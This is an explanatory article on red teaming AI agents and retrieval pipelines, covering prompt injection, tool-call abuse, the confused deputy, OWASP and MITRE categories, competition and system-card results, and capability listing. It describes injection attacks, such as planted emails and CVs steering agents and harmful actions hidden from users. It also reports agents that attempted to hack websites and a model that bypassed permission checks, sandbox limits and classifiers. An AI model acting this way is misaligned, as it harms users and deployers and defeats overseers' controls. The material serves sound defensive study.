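# Red teaming AI agents and retrieval pipelines: tool-call abuse, server-side request forgery and capability listing

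## Agents, retrieval pipelines and red teaming

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which can only write text, an agent can search a mailbox, query a database, run a command or pay a bill. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, as a real adversary would, to learn what that adversary could achieve. Red teams test agents because agents act on text, and much of that text comes from strangers who lack the permissions the agent usually holds. Retrieval pipelines raise a related problem. They load, index and fetch documents for a model to use in its answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

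### One request through an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in New York, the running example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The developer has already supplied a tool schema, which gives the model the tool's name, description and parameters. The name is "get_weather", the description is one line about current weather for a location, and the only required parameter is a city name or zip code. The model has access only to this schema, not to the code behind the tool.

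The schema reaches the model as text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any text the developer has written into one system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question. The model can then answer immediately or produce a tool call, a structured request to run an external function with arguments the model supplies. In this case, it requests the weather tool with "New York" as the argument.

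At this point nothing has run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that ordinary code, running either in the developer's application or on the model provider's servers, receives the request, executes the function and returns the result to the conversation. Testers need to know where this code runs because that determines whose network the request leaves from. The weather service returns 72°F and partly cloudy, and the model reads this and writes a sentence for the user. If the call had failed, the model would normally have received the error message so that it could correct its arguments and try again. Everything a tool returns, including error messages, therefore becomes input to the model.

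Most useful tasks take several rounds of this. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle of evaluating the prompt, calling tools and receiving results, which repeats as the task requires. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, follow an agent that pays a bill: it retrieves the bill, extracts the details, verifies the account, starts the transfer and confirms the payment. They write such a run as a trajectory,

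τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T),

where oₜ is what the agent observes at step t and aₜ is what it then does, including any tool call and its arguments. An early observation can alter every later action. In the bill-paying case one of the first things the agent observes is a document from outside the organisation.

Many developers once wrote these connections by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which servers offer tools and data to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The user works with an application called the host, which contains a client that connects to a server. The server offers tools, resources (data for the model's context) and reusable prompt templates. The client asks the server for its list of tools, the model picks one, and the client forwards the call. When the maintainers released a major revision in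 July 2026, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month across the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. However, according to the MCP overview, the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles on consent and tool safety. Application developers have to do that, so two agents that both support MCP may differ greatly in what they allow.

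### One question through a retrieval pipeline

A retrieval pipeline prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. In the loading stage, a program collects documents from sources such as a shared folder or a website, extracts their text and cuts it into passages. In a common design, the indexing stage then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and stores the embeddings in a vector database. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The system then places those passages in the prompt with the developer's instructions and the question, and the model writes an answer.

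NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a financial assistant. A user has asked about a company's quarterly net income and now wants its operating cash flow. The model's context contains the developer's instruction to be concise, the conversation so far, and two documents the system fetched about the company's results. The system assembles this text afresh for each question, so nobody reviewed that combination in advance.

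In the simplest pipelines, ordinary code decides when to retrieve and the model has no tools, so a hostile document can do harm mainly through the model's answer. In many agents, document search is one of the model's tools, so the passage comes back as a tool result to a model that may also be able to send email.

### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

A language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the tool schemas, the user's question, the retrieved passages and the tool results. Developers can label these parts, but the labels are also input that the model uses to predict what comes next. Prompt injection exploits this by adding text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

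SQL injection looks similar to prompt injection. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or a number, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value to the database separately so that it can never interpret the value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. A database engine can enforce the difference between instructions and data, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Operating systems can also mark areas of memory as data that the processor must not execute, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models.

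*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space without enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks on these models could become, and it does not cover architectures that enforce the separation.

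In practice, developers mark untrusted text with delimiters or special tokens and train models to give trusted instructions more weight, which helps somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as good engineering but not as a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about the published defences, but cautions that the studies behind them used different agents, attacks and success criteria. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model.

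A blanket rule against following instructions found in documents would not work either, because agents often need to follow them. A programmer who asks an agent to install a package wants it to follow the package's installation guide. The system has to decide which instructions to follow, but the model often has little reliable information about where text came from.

NIST classifies prompt injection by who attacks. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and types in the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the system will later read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the primary user is often the one harmed. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it, which the candidate can do without an account on the system. Zhu and Yang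 assume an attacker of about this strength in their experiments. The attacker has one chance to place text in one source, and can't influence the user's request or intervene once the agent starts.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where text or requests pass between parties with different authority and should be checked. Agents have several, and some are easy to overlook.

The first boundary is between the user and the agent. An employee's personal assistant may have roughly the employee's own permissions, but a company's support agent can read records that the customer chatting with it cannot. Retrieved content forms another boundary, where the relevant party is anyone who can write to the source, which for an inbox means anyone who has the address.

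A tool server's descriptions and results both enter the model's context, and the server's operator receives whatever arguments the model sends. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to guard against data leaks.

The machine that runs a tool can often reach internal network addresses that the public internet cannot. An attacker who can choose where the tool sends its request may be able to make the server contact a destination that the attacker has no legitimate way to reach. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

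Credentials matter in all of these, because a tool usually acts with somebody's password or access token. MCP lets a server tailor its list of tools to the caller's authorisation. A model may also pass handles, which are identifiers such as a shopping-basket number, from one call to the next. Under MCP's guidance, a server that authenticates callers should check on every call that the caller may use the handle, since knowing a handle does not prove permission to use it.

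Security engineers have long called the failure at these boundaries the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program with legitimate authority to misuse it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, describe the agent as a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf, so a small deviation in what it follows can lead to a large one in its actions. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes text from that party.

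*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* builds a fuller design on the same premise. It treats the model as an untrusted component and puts the checks at the action boundary, the interfaces the agent uses to reach files, commands, the network and stored state. Under its definitions, a forbidden action that the system blocks before execution is not a security violation, even if the model followed the attacker's text exactly. A tester who examines only the model's output would count the same event as a successful attack.

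### Red teaming and its neighbours

NIST's *red team* entry, the official US definition, describes a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. The group's purpose is to demonstrate the impact of successful attacks and show what works for the defenders. People who test AI use the term more loosely. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers "structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems" as a working definition and reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria.

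The word "agent" also causes confusion. Xu and colleagues distinguish the security of agents themselves from the use of agents to attack or defend other systems. Red teaming an agent concerns the first, since the agent is the target. A model that is very good at breaking into networks may still be easy to mislead with a planted email, so a test of one ability is poor evidence about the other. The two activities overlap when a red team uses one model to write attacks on another.

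Three other kinds of testing overlap with red teaming. The table gives their typical forms.

| | Who attacks | What the organiser fixes in advance | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | An authorised team that plays a chosen adversary | Goals, threat model and rules of engagement; the team chooses its attacks | Demonstrated attacks, their impact and advice to defenders |
| Benchmark | A program that treats every system alike | Tasks, places for hostile text, the test of success and often the attacks | A score for comparing systems |
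| Penetration test | Assessors under stated constraints | The system in scope and the constraints | Weaknesses the assessors could exploit in that system |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the terms | Scope, conduct rules and payment terms | Individual reports, with payment for valid ones |

Red teaming is hardest to separate from penetration testing. NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects seven definitions, and in one of them evaluators mimic real-world attacks using real attackers' tools, which many people would call red teaming. The main difference is that penetration testers check whether someone can get round the security features of a particular system, while red teamers start from an adversary and test how far it would get, taking the defenders into account.

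*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation has blurred the line between red teaming and benchmarks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, pairs ordinary user tasks with fixed places where hostile text can appear, in simulated banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. Zhu and Yang used it to train an attack generator that learns from how far each attempt gets. On the workplace-chat tasks, their generator reached the attacker's goal in 77.1% of cases, against 58.3% for the strongest automatic method they compared it with. Since a better attacker can raise the success rate on the same benchmark, a low rate may reflect a weak attacker as much as a strong system, and part of a red team's job is to look for stronger attackers.

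There is some disagreement about who should red team AI agents and retrieval pipelines. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers, but none of the cyber papers, involved an attack on an AI component. The AI papers reported no scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of conventional software, though teams may do more than they publish. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming and adopt the latter's explicit threat models, rules of engagement and reporting duties. Their opponents argue that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own disclosure centres and bounty programmes. The case for merging seems stronger for agents, because hostile text may enter through the model and cause damage in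 ordinary software, and a team that can test only one of the two will miss how they connect.

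## What counts as tool-call abuse

Tool-call abuse means making an agent use a tool in a way its owner or user did not authorise. The owner is whoever deploys the agent and supplies its tools and credentials. Abuse requires an effect, such as an email sent or a record changed, so a hostile call that the surrounding software blocks is only an attempt.

People often mislabel tool-call abuse, for example as jailbreaking. A jailbreak makes a model break rules that its provider trained into it, usually because the user wants the result. Someone who gets a coding agent on their own computer to write malware has jailbroken the model. However harmful the malware, this is not tool-call abuse, because the tools did what their owner wanted.

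Prompt injection can cause tool-call abuse, but an injection may lead only to a false answer, with no tool call. Abuse can also happen without an injection, for instance when a customer asks a support agent for another customer's records and the agent fetches them.

Tool-call abuse can happen even when the tool works exactly as its programmer intended. It differs from a flaw in the tool itself, such as a file-reading tool that should serve one folder but never checks which folder the caller asked for. Any caller can exploit that flaw, and a programmer can fix it in the tool's code. A malicious tool, which an attacker wrote or altered, can steal data even when the agent calls it for its advertised purpose. If its description also tricks the agent into misusing a legitimate tool, the malicious tool has caused tool-call abuse.

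### The confused deputy

Hardy introduced the idea of the confused deputy in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own system directory, so staff had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

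The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until staff gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output in a file would then hand the compiler a capability for that file, but could not hand over one for the billing file without having the right to use it.

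A company's support agent fits this story closely. It acts for the customer but uses the company's credentials, and it typically identifies records by text, such as an account number. A customer who supplies someone else's number is doing what the Tymshare user did. The company could prevent this by limiting the agent's database tool to the records of the customer in the conversation.

The comparison fits indirect prompt injection less closely. The Tymshare user could choose only a file name, while a planted email may influence which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and in what order. The attacker also did not start the program. The user started the agent and properly gave it access to a mailbox, which the attacker exploits. Separating the user's authority from the owner's would not help, because the agent is already using the user's authority when it serves the attacker's purpose.

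*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gives the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted results. Agents can rarely meet that standard in full, because people often deploy them to read and act on messages from strangers.

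### OWASP's categories

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, has "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" (ASI02) as the second entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI02 Explained* includes combinations of tools that produce an outcome none of them was authorised to deliver. On these accounts, OWASP's category is broader than tool-call abuse, since an ambiguous prompt can cause an agent to misuse a tool with no attacker present.

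Giskard (2025) lists all ten categories, several of which overlap with tool misuse. Suppose a planted email leads an agent to make a payment with credentials it inherited from a finance officer. The change of objective is Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), the payment is tool misuse (ASI02), and the use of the credentials may be Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03). Compromised tools belong under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), yet Zealynx classifies a 2025 tool-poisoning attack involving WhatsApp under ASI02. Red teams that count findings by category should record the cause and the effect separately, because otherwise two teams could report different totals for the same incidents.

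### Hard cases

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that follows a planted instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user may miss the deadline. The assistant had permission to mark messages as read, but this is still tool-call abuse because permission to use a tool does not extend to every argument the tool accepts. A tester therefore has to check what the user authorised for the task as well as which tools are permitted.

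Tool calls that are harmless individually can also do harm in sequence. For example, an agent might read a confidential spreadsheet and then email a supplier, both of which its user is allowed to do. Each call would pass a permission check, but the sequence is abuse if a planted instruction led the agent to put the spreadsheet's figures in the email. Testers can recognise this abuse only by following the data from one call to the next.

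The attacker can be the agent's own user or an outsider. A customer who talks a support agent into an undeserved refund wants the refund, but the money belongs to the company. When a stranger's email makes an assistant forward a user's files, the user is the victim. The definition covers both cases if each party can authorise only the use of what it controls. Under that reading, a support agent that follows company policy and refuses a refund has not abused its tools, even if the customer objects. The two attackers need different tests, because the customer can argue with the agent at length while the stranger may get to send only one message.

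### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent may also break rules without anyone trying to make it. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of a security service that scans web addresses. AI agents had used the service to get round limits on their internet access. In May and June 2026, agents doing ordinary data retrieval also tried to exploit security weaknesses in the websites of the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data platform Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare after normal methods had failed.

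Cable and colleagues, who published through the research lab Transluce, linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They saw no sign that any of the three attempts succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. On the day they published, the Australian government said that in June OpenAI agents had hacked an agency that holds Medicare data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the agents accessed non-public information and gained write access to file servers. OpenAI said its agents had taken actions it did not intend. Cable and colleagues think this incident probably overlaps with the one they found.

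More cases followed within days. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with sites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and with Census Bureau data. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company found no evidence of a compromise and that its agents had accessed only public information there. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) then described failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*.

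These incidents are not tool-call abuse as defined here, because there is no evidence that anyone steered the agents towards the break-ins. Cable and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with the agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, though it does not prove this. Even if OpenAI's training did cause the break-ins, a developer that sets a data-retrieval task is not seeking a break-in. Calling the incidents abuse would blur the difference between an attack and an accident, so "overstepping" seems a better word.

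Red teams should still test for overstepping, since the damage can be the same and a test that only plants hostile text may miss it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a milder form. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

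### The 2026 indirect-injection competition

The largest body of evidence here on attacks by third parties comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with government AI institutes and several model developers. The prize pool was $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and succeeded 8,648 times. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with specialised tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard.

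Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with one place left open for the attacker's text, such as part of an email, a code file or a web page. The attacker could read the conversation and knew which harmful action to cause. The agent then took one turn, in which it could call tools several times. The organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, so the agent usually had a legitimate reason to have access to the tool it misused.

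In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and conceal it, giving the user no clue to the action or the injection in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a judge model scored the answer. The organisers required concealment because they reasoned that users tend to read only the final answer, since an agent's log of tool calls is often too long to inspect. Seven scenarios had no concealment condition, and two relied on the judge model alone.

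Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate tool-call abuse because the concealment condition excludes cases where an agent takes a harmful action, such as sending money to a thief, and then admits it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other criteria in only 23.7% of its harmful cases, so its harmful calls were about four times as common as its published success rate.

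The organisers divided successes by all attempts, including those never submitted for judging, which lowers the rates further. Participants could try an attack and look at the response before deciding whether to submit it. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attacks.

Real attackers usually know much less about the conversation and the agent's tools, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns, and they ran most of the models with extended reasoning switched off.

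The differences between models seem more informative than the absolute rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. General ability explained little of the differences, as its correlation with the success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Developers of some tested models sponsored the contest and co-wrote the paper, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

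Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks.

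### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the competition, and they publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August, and The Decoder gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July.

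| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated red-teaming model | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect attacks, average | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect attacks, average | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
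| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

OpenAI's figures are not comparable with Anthropic's because the tests used different attacks and different numbers of attempts, and the number of attempts greatly affects the success rate. In OpenAI's results, indirect attacks on Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. That ratio is rough because the two tests used different attacks, but a low attack success rate in chat is clearly weak evidence that the same model is safe as an agent.

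Anthropic's September cards report further progress. Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. However, it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, and it refused users' malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A model can evidently become better at resisting injected instructions while refusing fewer of its users' harmful requests. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so these results describe an earlier version.

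Scores are also difficult to interpret because they may describe either the model alone or the model with added safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and on 0.5% with them. A deployer who builds an agent on the same model without those safeguards should expect a rate closer to 31.5%.

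### Training models and limiting tools

Developers can train models to resist hostile text, and deployers can limit what an agent's tools may do. A simple bound shows how these remedies relate. If an agent reads n hostile inputs, each succeeds with probability p, and the tools allow a loss of at most L per success, then

expected loss ≤ n × p × L.

Training lowers the attack success rate, p, and tool limits lower the harm from each successful attack, L. At a success rate of 0.5%, 1,000 hostile emails would produce five successful attacks on average, and whether that is tolerable depends almost entirely on L.

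There is good evidence that training helps. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Training also keeps the agent useful, because the agent retains all its tools. But p can change for the same model, because attackers look for whatever still works. In the competition, successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate against every model, including the most robust. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Training an agent to ignore strangers' instructions also does not address overstepping, which involves no hostile instruction.

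Limits on an agent's tools work regardless of why it makes a bad call. An agent that cannot send email will not leak a file by email, even if an injection, a persuasive user or its own overeagerness leads it to try. After its series of incidents, OpenAI took the drastic step of ending internet access for frontier models during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the system's design, including ones that restrict agents' capabilities and keep untrusted text from controlling what the agent does next. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes using Hardy's capabilities to do this.

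Tool limits are weak mainly because the job often requires the dangerous tool. An email assistant that could not mark messages as read would be safe from the deadline attack but less useful. Finer rules can help, but they become hard to manage. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission opened holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones.

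Limits can also fail. Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks, and an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated this incident as low severity, but deployers should still enforce limits in software the agent cannot change and test those limits separately from the model.

Relying on either remedy alone therefore seems unwise. Where the task does not require an action, removing the tool is more dependable because the model does not have to recognise an attack. Training matters most where the agent must keep a powerful tool and act on what strangers send. An agent that pays bills is a difficult example because the account number comes from the bill itself. Permission to pay only "this bill" would still allow payment to a thief who had altered it. The deployer could have ordinary software check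 the account against a register of known suppliers, or ask a person to approve each new payee. That person should see the actual account number and amount from the tool call, because a compromised agent may give an innocent summary of what it is about to do.

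## Capability listing: when revealing an agent's tools is a weakness

Capability listing means learning which tools, data sources and instructions an agent has, by asking it or by other means. It does no damage by itself, since it sends no email and changes no record. Red teams do it early because the list shows them which attacks are worth trying. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, did this in an exercise on an agent. Security organisations and AI companies disagree about whether revealing the list is a weakness in its own right.

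### What an agent can reveal, and how

Tool names give a rough idea of what an agent can do. The full schemas reveal more, for instance that a payment tool accepts any account number. An agent may also reveal its system instructions, the data sources it can search and its triggers (the events that start it, such as an incoming email). Permissions are harder to learn this way because they don't have to appear in the schema. For example, a payment tool may reject amounts above $100 or wait for a manager's approval.

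The simplest way to list an agent's tools is to ask the model. It can repeat the schemas and instructions it was given, although models sometimes invent tools they don't have. A protocol's own listing function, such as MCP's, is more reliable because the list comes directly from the server and doesn't depend on the model disclosing it.

Configuration files and dashboards can reveal the most. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, the files define an agent's tools, system prompts, behavioural settings and credentials for external services. Deployers can use ordinary access controls to restrict who reads a file or connects to a server, but they can't control what a model writes as firmly.

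### Reconnaissance and the ATLAS entries

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target in order to plan an attack on it. *ATLAS*, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, is maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It distinguishes reconnaissance from discovery, in which attackers who have typically already got into a system explore it before deciding what to do. The distinction is less clear for agents, because a customer can ask a support agent about its tools without breaking into anything.

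The main entry on capability listing is MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, published in September 2025. It describes how an attacker can open an agent's dashboard, read its configuration files or question the agent itself to help with targeting. MITRE published three narrower entries at the same time and added a fourth in March 2026.

MITRE's *Tool Definitions* covers attackers finding out which tools an agent has. They can then tell which actions the agent could perform, which other systems it reaches and whether it can send data out, such as by email. *Embedded Knowledge* covers finding out which data sources the agent uses, which may hold customer records, internal policies or even credentials. *Activation Triggers* covers finding out which events start the agent, since someone outside the organisation could supply such an event and start it.

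The newest entry, MITRE's *Call Chains*, covers the series of functions through which a program passes a piece of data. Some chains lead from a user's input or a model's output to a function that executes code, and an attacker who finds one knows where to look for a way to run their own code on the machine.

MITRE also grades each method by the evidence for it. In the July 2026 release, it grades the discovery of agent configurations as "Demonstrated" and stealing data through an agent's tools as "Realized", the higher grade, which is for methods seen in real attacks. The lower grade is weak evidence that real attackers don't ask agents to list their tools, since such requests look ordinary and victims may never notice them.

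An ATLAS entry is also not enough to show that a capability listing is a weakness. MITRE's catalogue records what attackers may do, including reading the target's journal papers and technical blogs, and few people would call publishing those a vulnerability. A red team still has to show that the system's owner should have prevented the listing.

### Testing the case for a finding

A capability listing is worth reporting as a weakness if it reveals facts that are not already public, those facts make a later attack easier or better aimed, and the deployer could withhold them in a way that is worth the drawbacks. If any of these conditions fails, the deployer has little to fix.

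*Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, a section of the published threat model for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, rates the remaining risk from tool enumeration (getting the agent to list its tools) as low because "tools are generally documented". OpenClaw has no specific defence against enumeration, and the section suggests only that developers consider controlling which tools are visible. It rates the extraction of sensitive data from a session as a medium risk, even though OpenClaw keeps different senders' sessions separate.

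The low rating seems right for tools that come with a product, since anyone can read about them. It is less convincing for tools that a deployer adds, such as a payroll connection, because no public manual describes them. Testers should also look beyond the official documentation, since Willison found in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's rules for outside testers described its code-running tool more usefully.

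Whether a fact is public also depends on the attacker. If a company has trained all its staff to use an agent's expense tool, a dishonest employee already knows about the tool, but a stranger who emails the company may not.

The second premise is plausible, but how much a listing helps an attacker will vary. Many agents can search, read files and send email, so an attacker can often guess those tools without a listing. A listing should help most when the agent has an unusual tool or an unexpected data source. In tests of ToolSiphon, a published attack on agents, knowing an agent's other tools improved the results. The 2026 indirect-injection competition can't show how large the gain usually is, because every attacker in it had inside knowledge.

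How much a tool listing helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's access to the agent. A customer who can chat with it at length may discover its tools by trial and error, so a listing only saves time. A stranger who can plant just one message would gain more from a listing because they can't experiment, but they can't normally see the agent's answers. The risk is greatest when an attacker can do both, for example by questioning an agent as a customer and then planting text for other users of the same agent. MITRE notes that attackers may use what they discover about an agent's configuration to target planted prompts more precisely.

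The third premise is the weakest when the listing comes from conversation. A developer can train a model not to reveal its instructions, but OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that this doesn't guarantee they will stay secret, and prefers a separate system that inspects the output. OWASP expects attackers to work out many of an application's restrictions by using it and watching what happens, even if the exact wording of the instructions stays hidden.

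Users have good reasons to ask what an assistant can do, and an agent that won't tell them is less useful and harder to audit. A filter strict enough to stop every leak would probably also block some harmless answers.

A better way to withhold a tool is to leave it out of the model's context when the current user has no right to use it, as MCP allows. The model then can't repeat the tool's schema, whatever the user asks. This only works for tools the user shouldn't have, because any tool the user needs must be in the model's context.

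### Secrecy as a defence

OWASP includes system prompt disclosure in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, but says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that disclosing one is not the real risk. In OWASP's view, the risk comes from what the developer has put in the prompt or relied on it to do. The developer may have stored a password there, or asked the model to enforce permissions that ordinary software should enforce.

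OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt includes a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000. Knowing these limits helps an attacker exceed them only if the bank relies on the model to enforce them. OWASP writes that the information lets attackers get round the limits, but it doesn't if the bank's payment system checks every transaction. If the bank does rely on the model, a customer might get it to ignore the limits without ever having seen the prompt.

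A prompt that names the type of database behind a tool could help an attacker tailor an SQL injection to it. The flaw would be in the tool, but deployers rarely know that they have fixed every such flaw, and knowing the database type saves the attacker some effort. Leaving the database type out of the prompt is therefore sensible when the model doesn't need it.

Still, OWASP seems right on the main point. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. If a deployer couldn't safely publish its own, the prompt probably contains something that belongs elsewhere, or the deployer is relying on it for a job that other software should do. A red team that recommends only hiding the prompt would leave that problem unfixed.

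### What bug bounties pay for

Companies that pay outsiders for security reports have had to take a position on this, and most have decided against paying for disclosure alone.

Microsoft's position has changed the most. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) based the severity of a leak on how confidential the leaked data was, and named the system prompt as one kind of data that might leak. By June 2026, under Microsoft's severity rules, extracting a service's system prompt by any means "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Extracting another user's input still counts as one, rated Important (the second-highest grade) if the data is confidential and Low if it is general or public. Much like OpenClaw, Microsoft ranks people's data above the agent's configuration.

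Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for a qualifying report, but attacks that aim to leak the system prompt typically earn nothing, and neither does disclosing server names. In December 2024, Microsoft excluded leaks that the model had made up, and it now excludes real ones too.

Google took a middle position in its original rules, accepting reports of prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information (Google, 2023). A year later, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that valid bugs are harder to define partly because developers configure much of a generative AI product in ordinary language.

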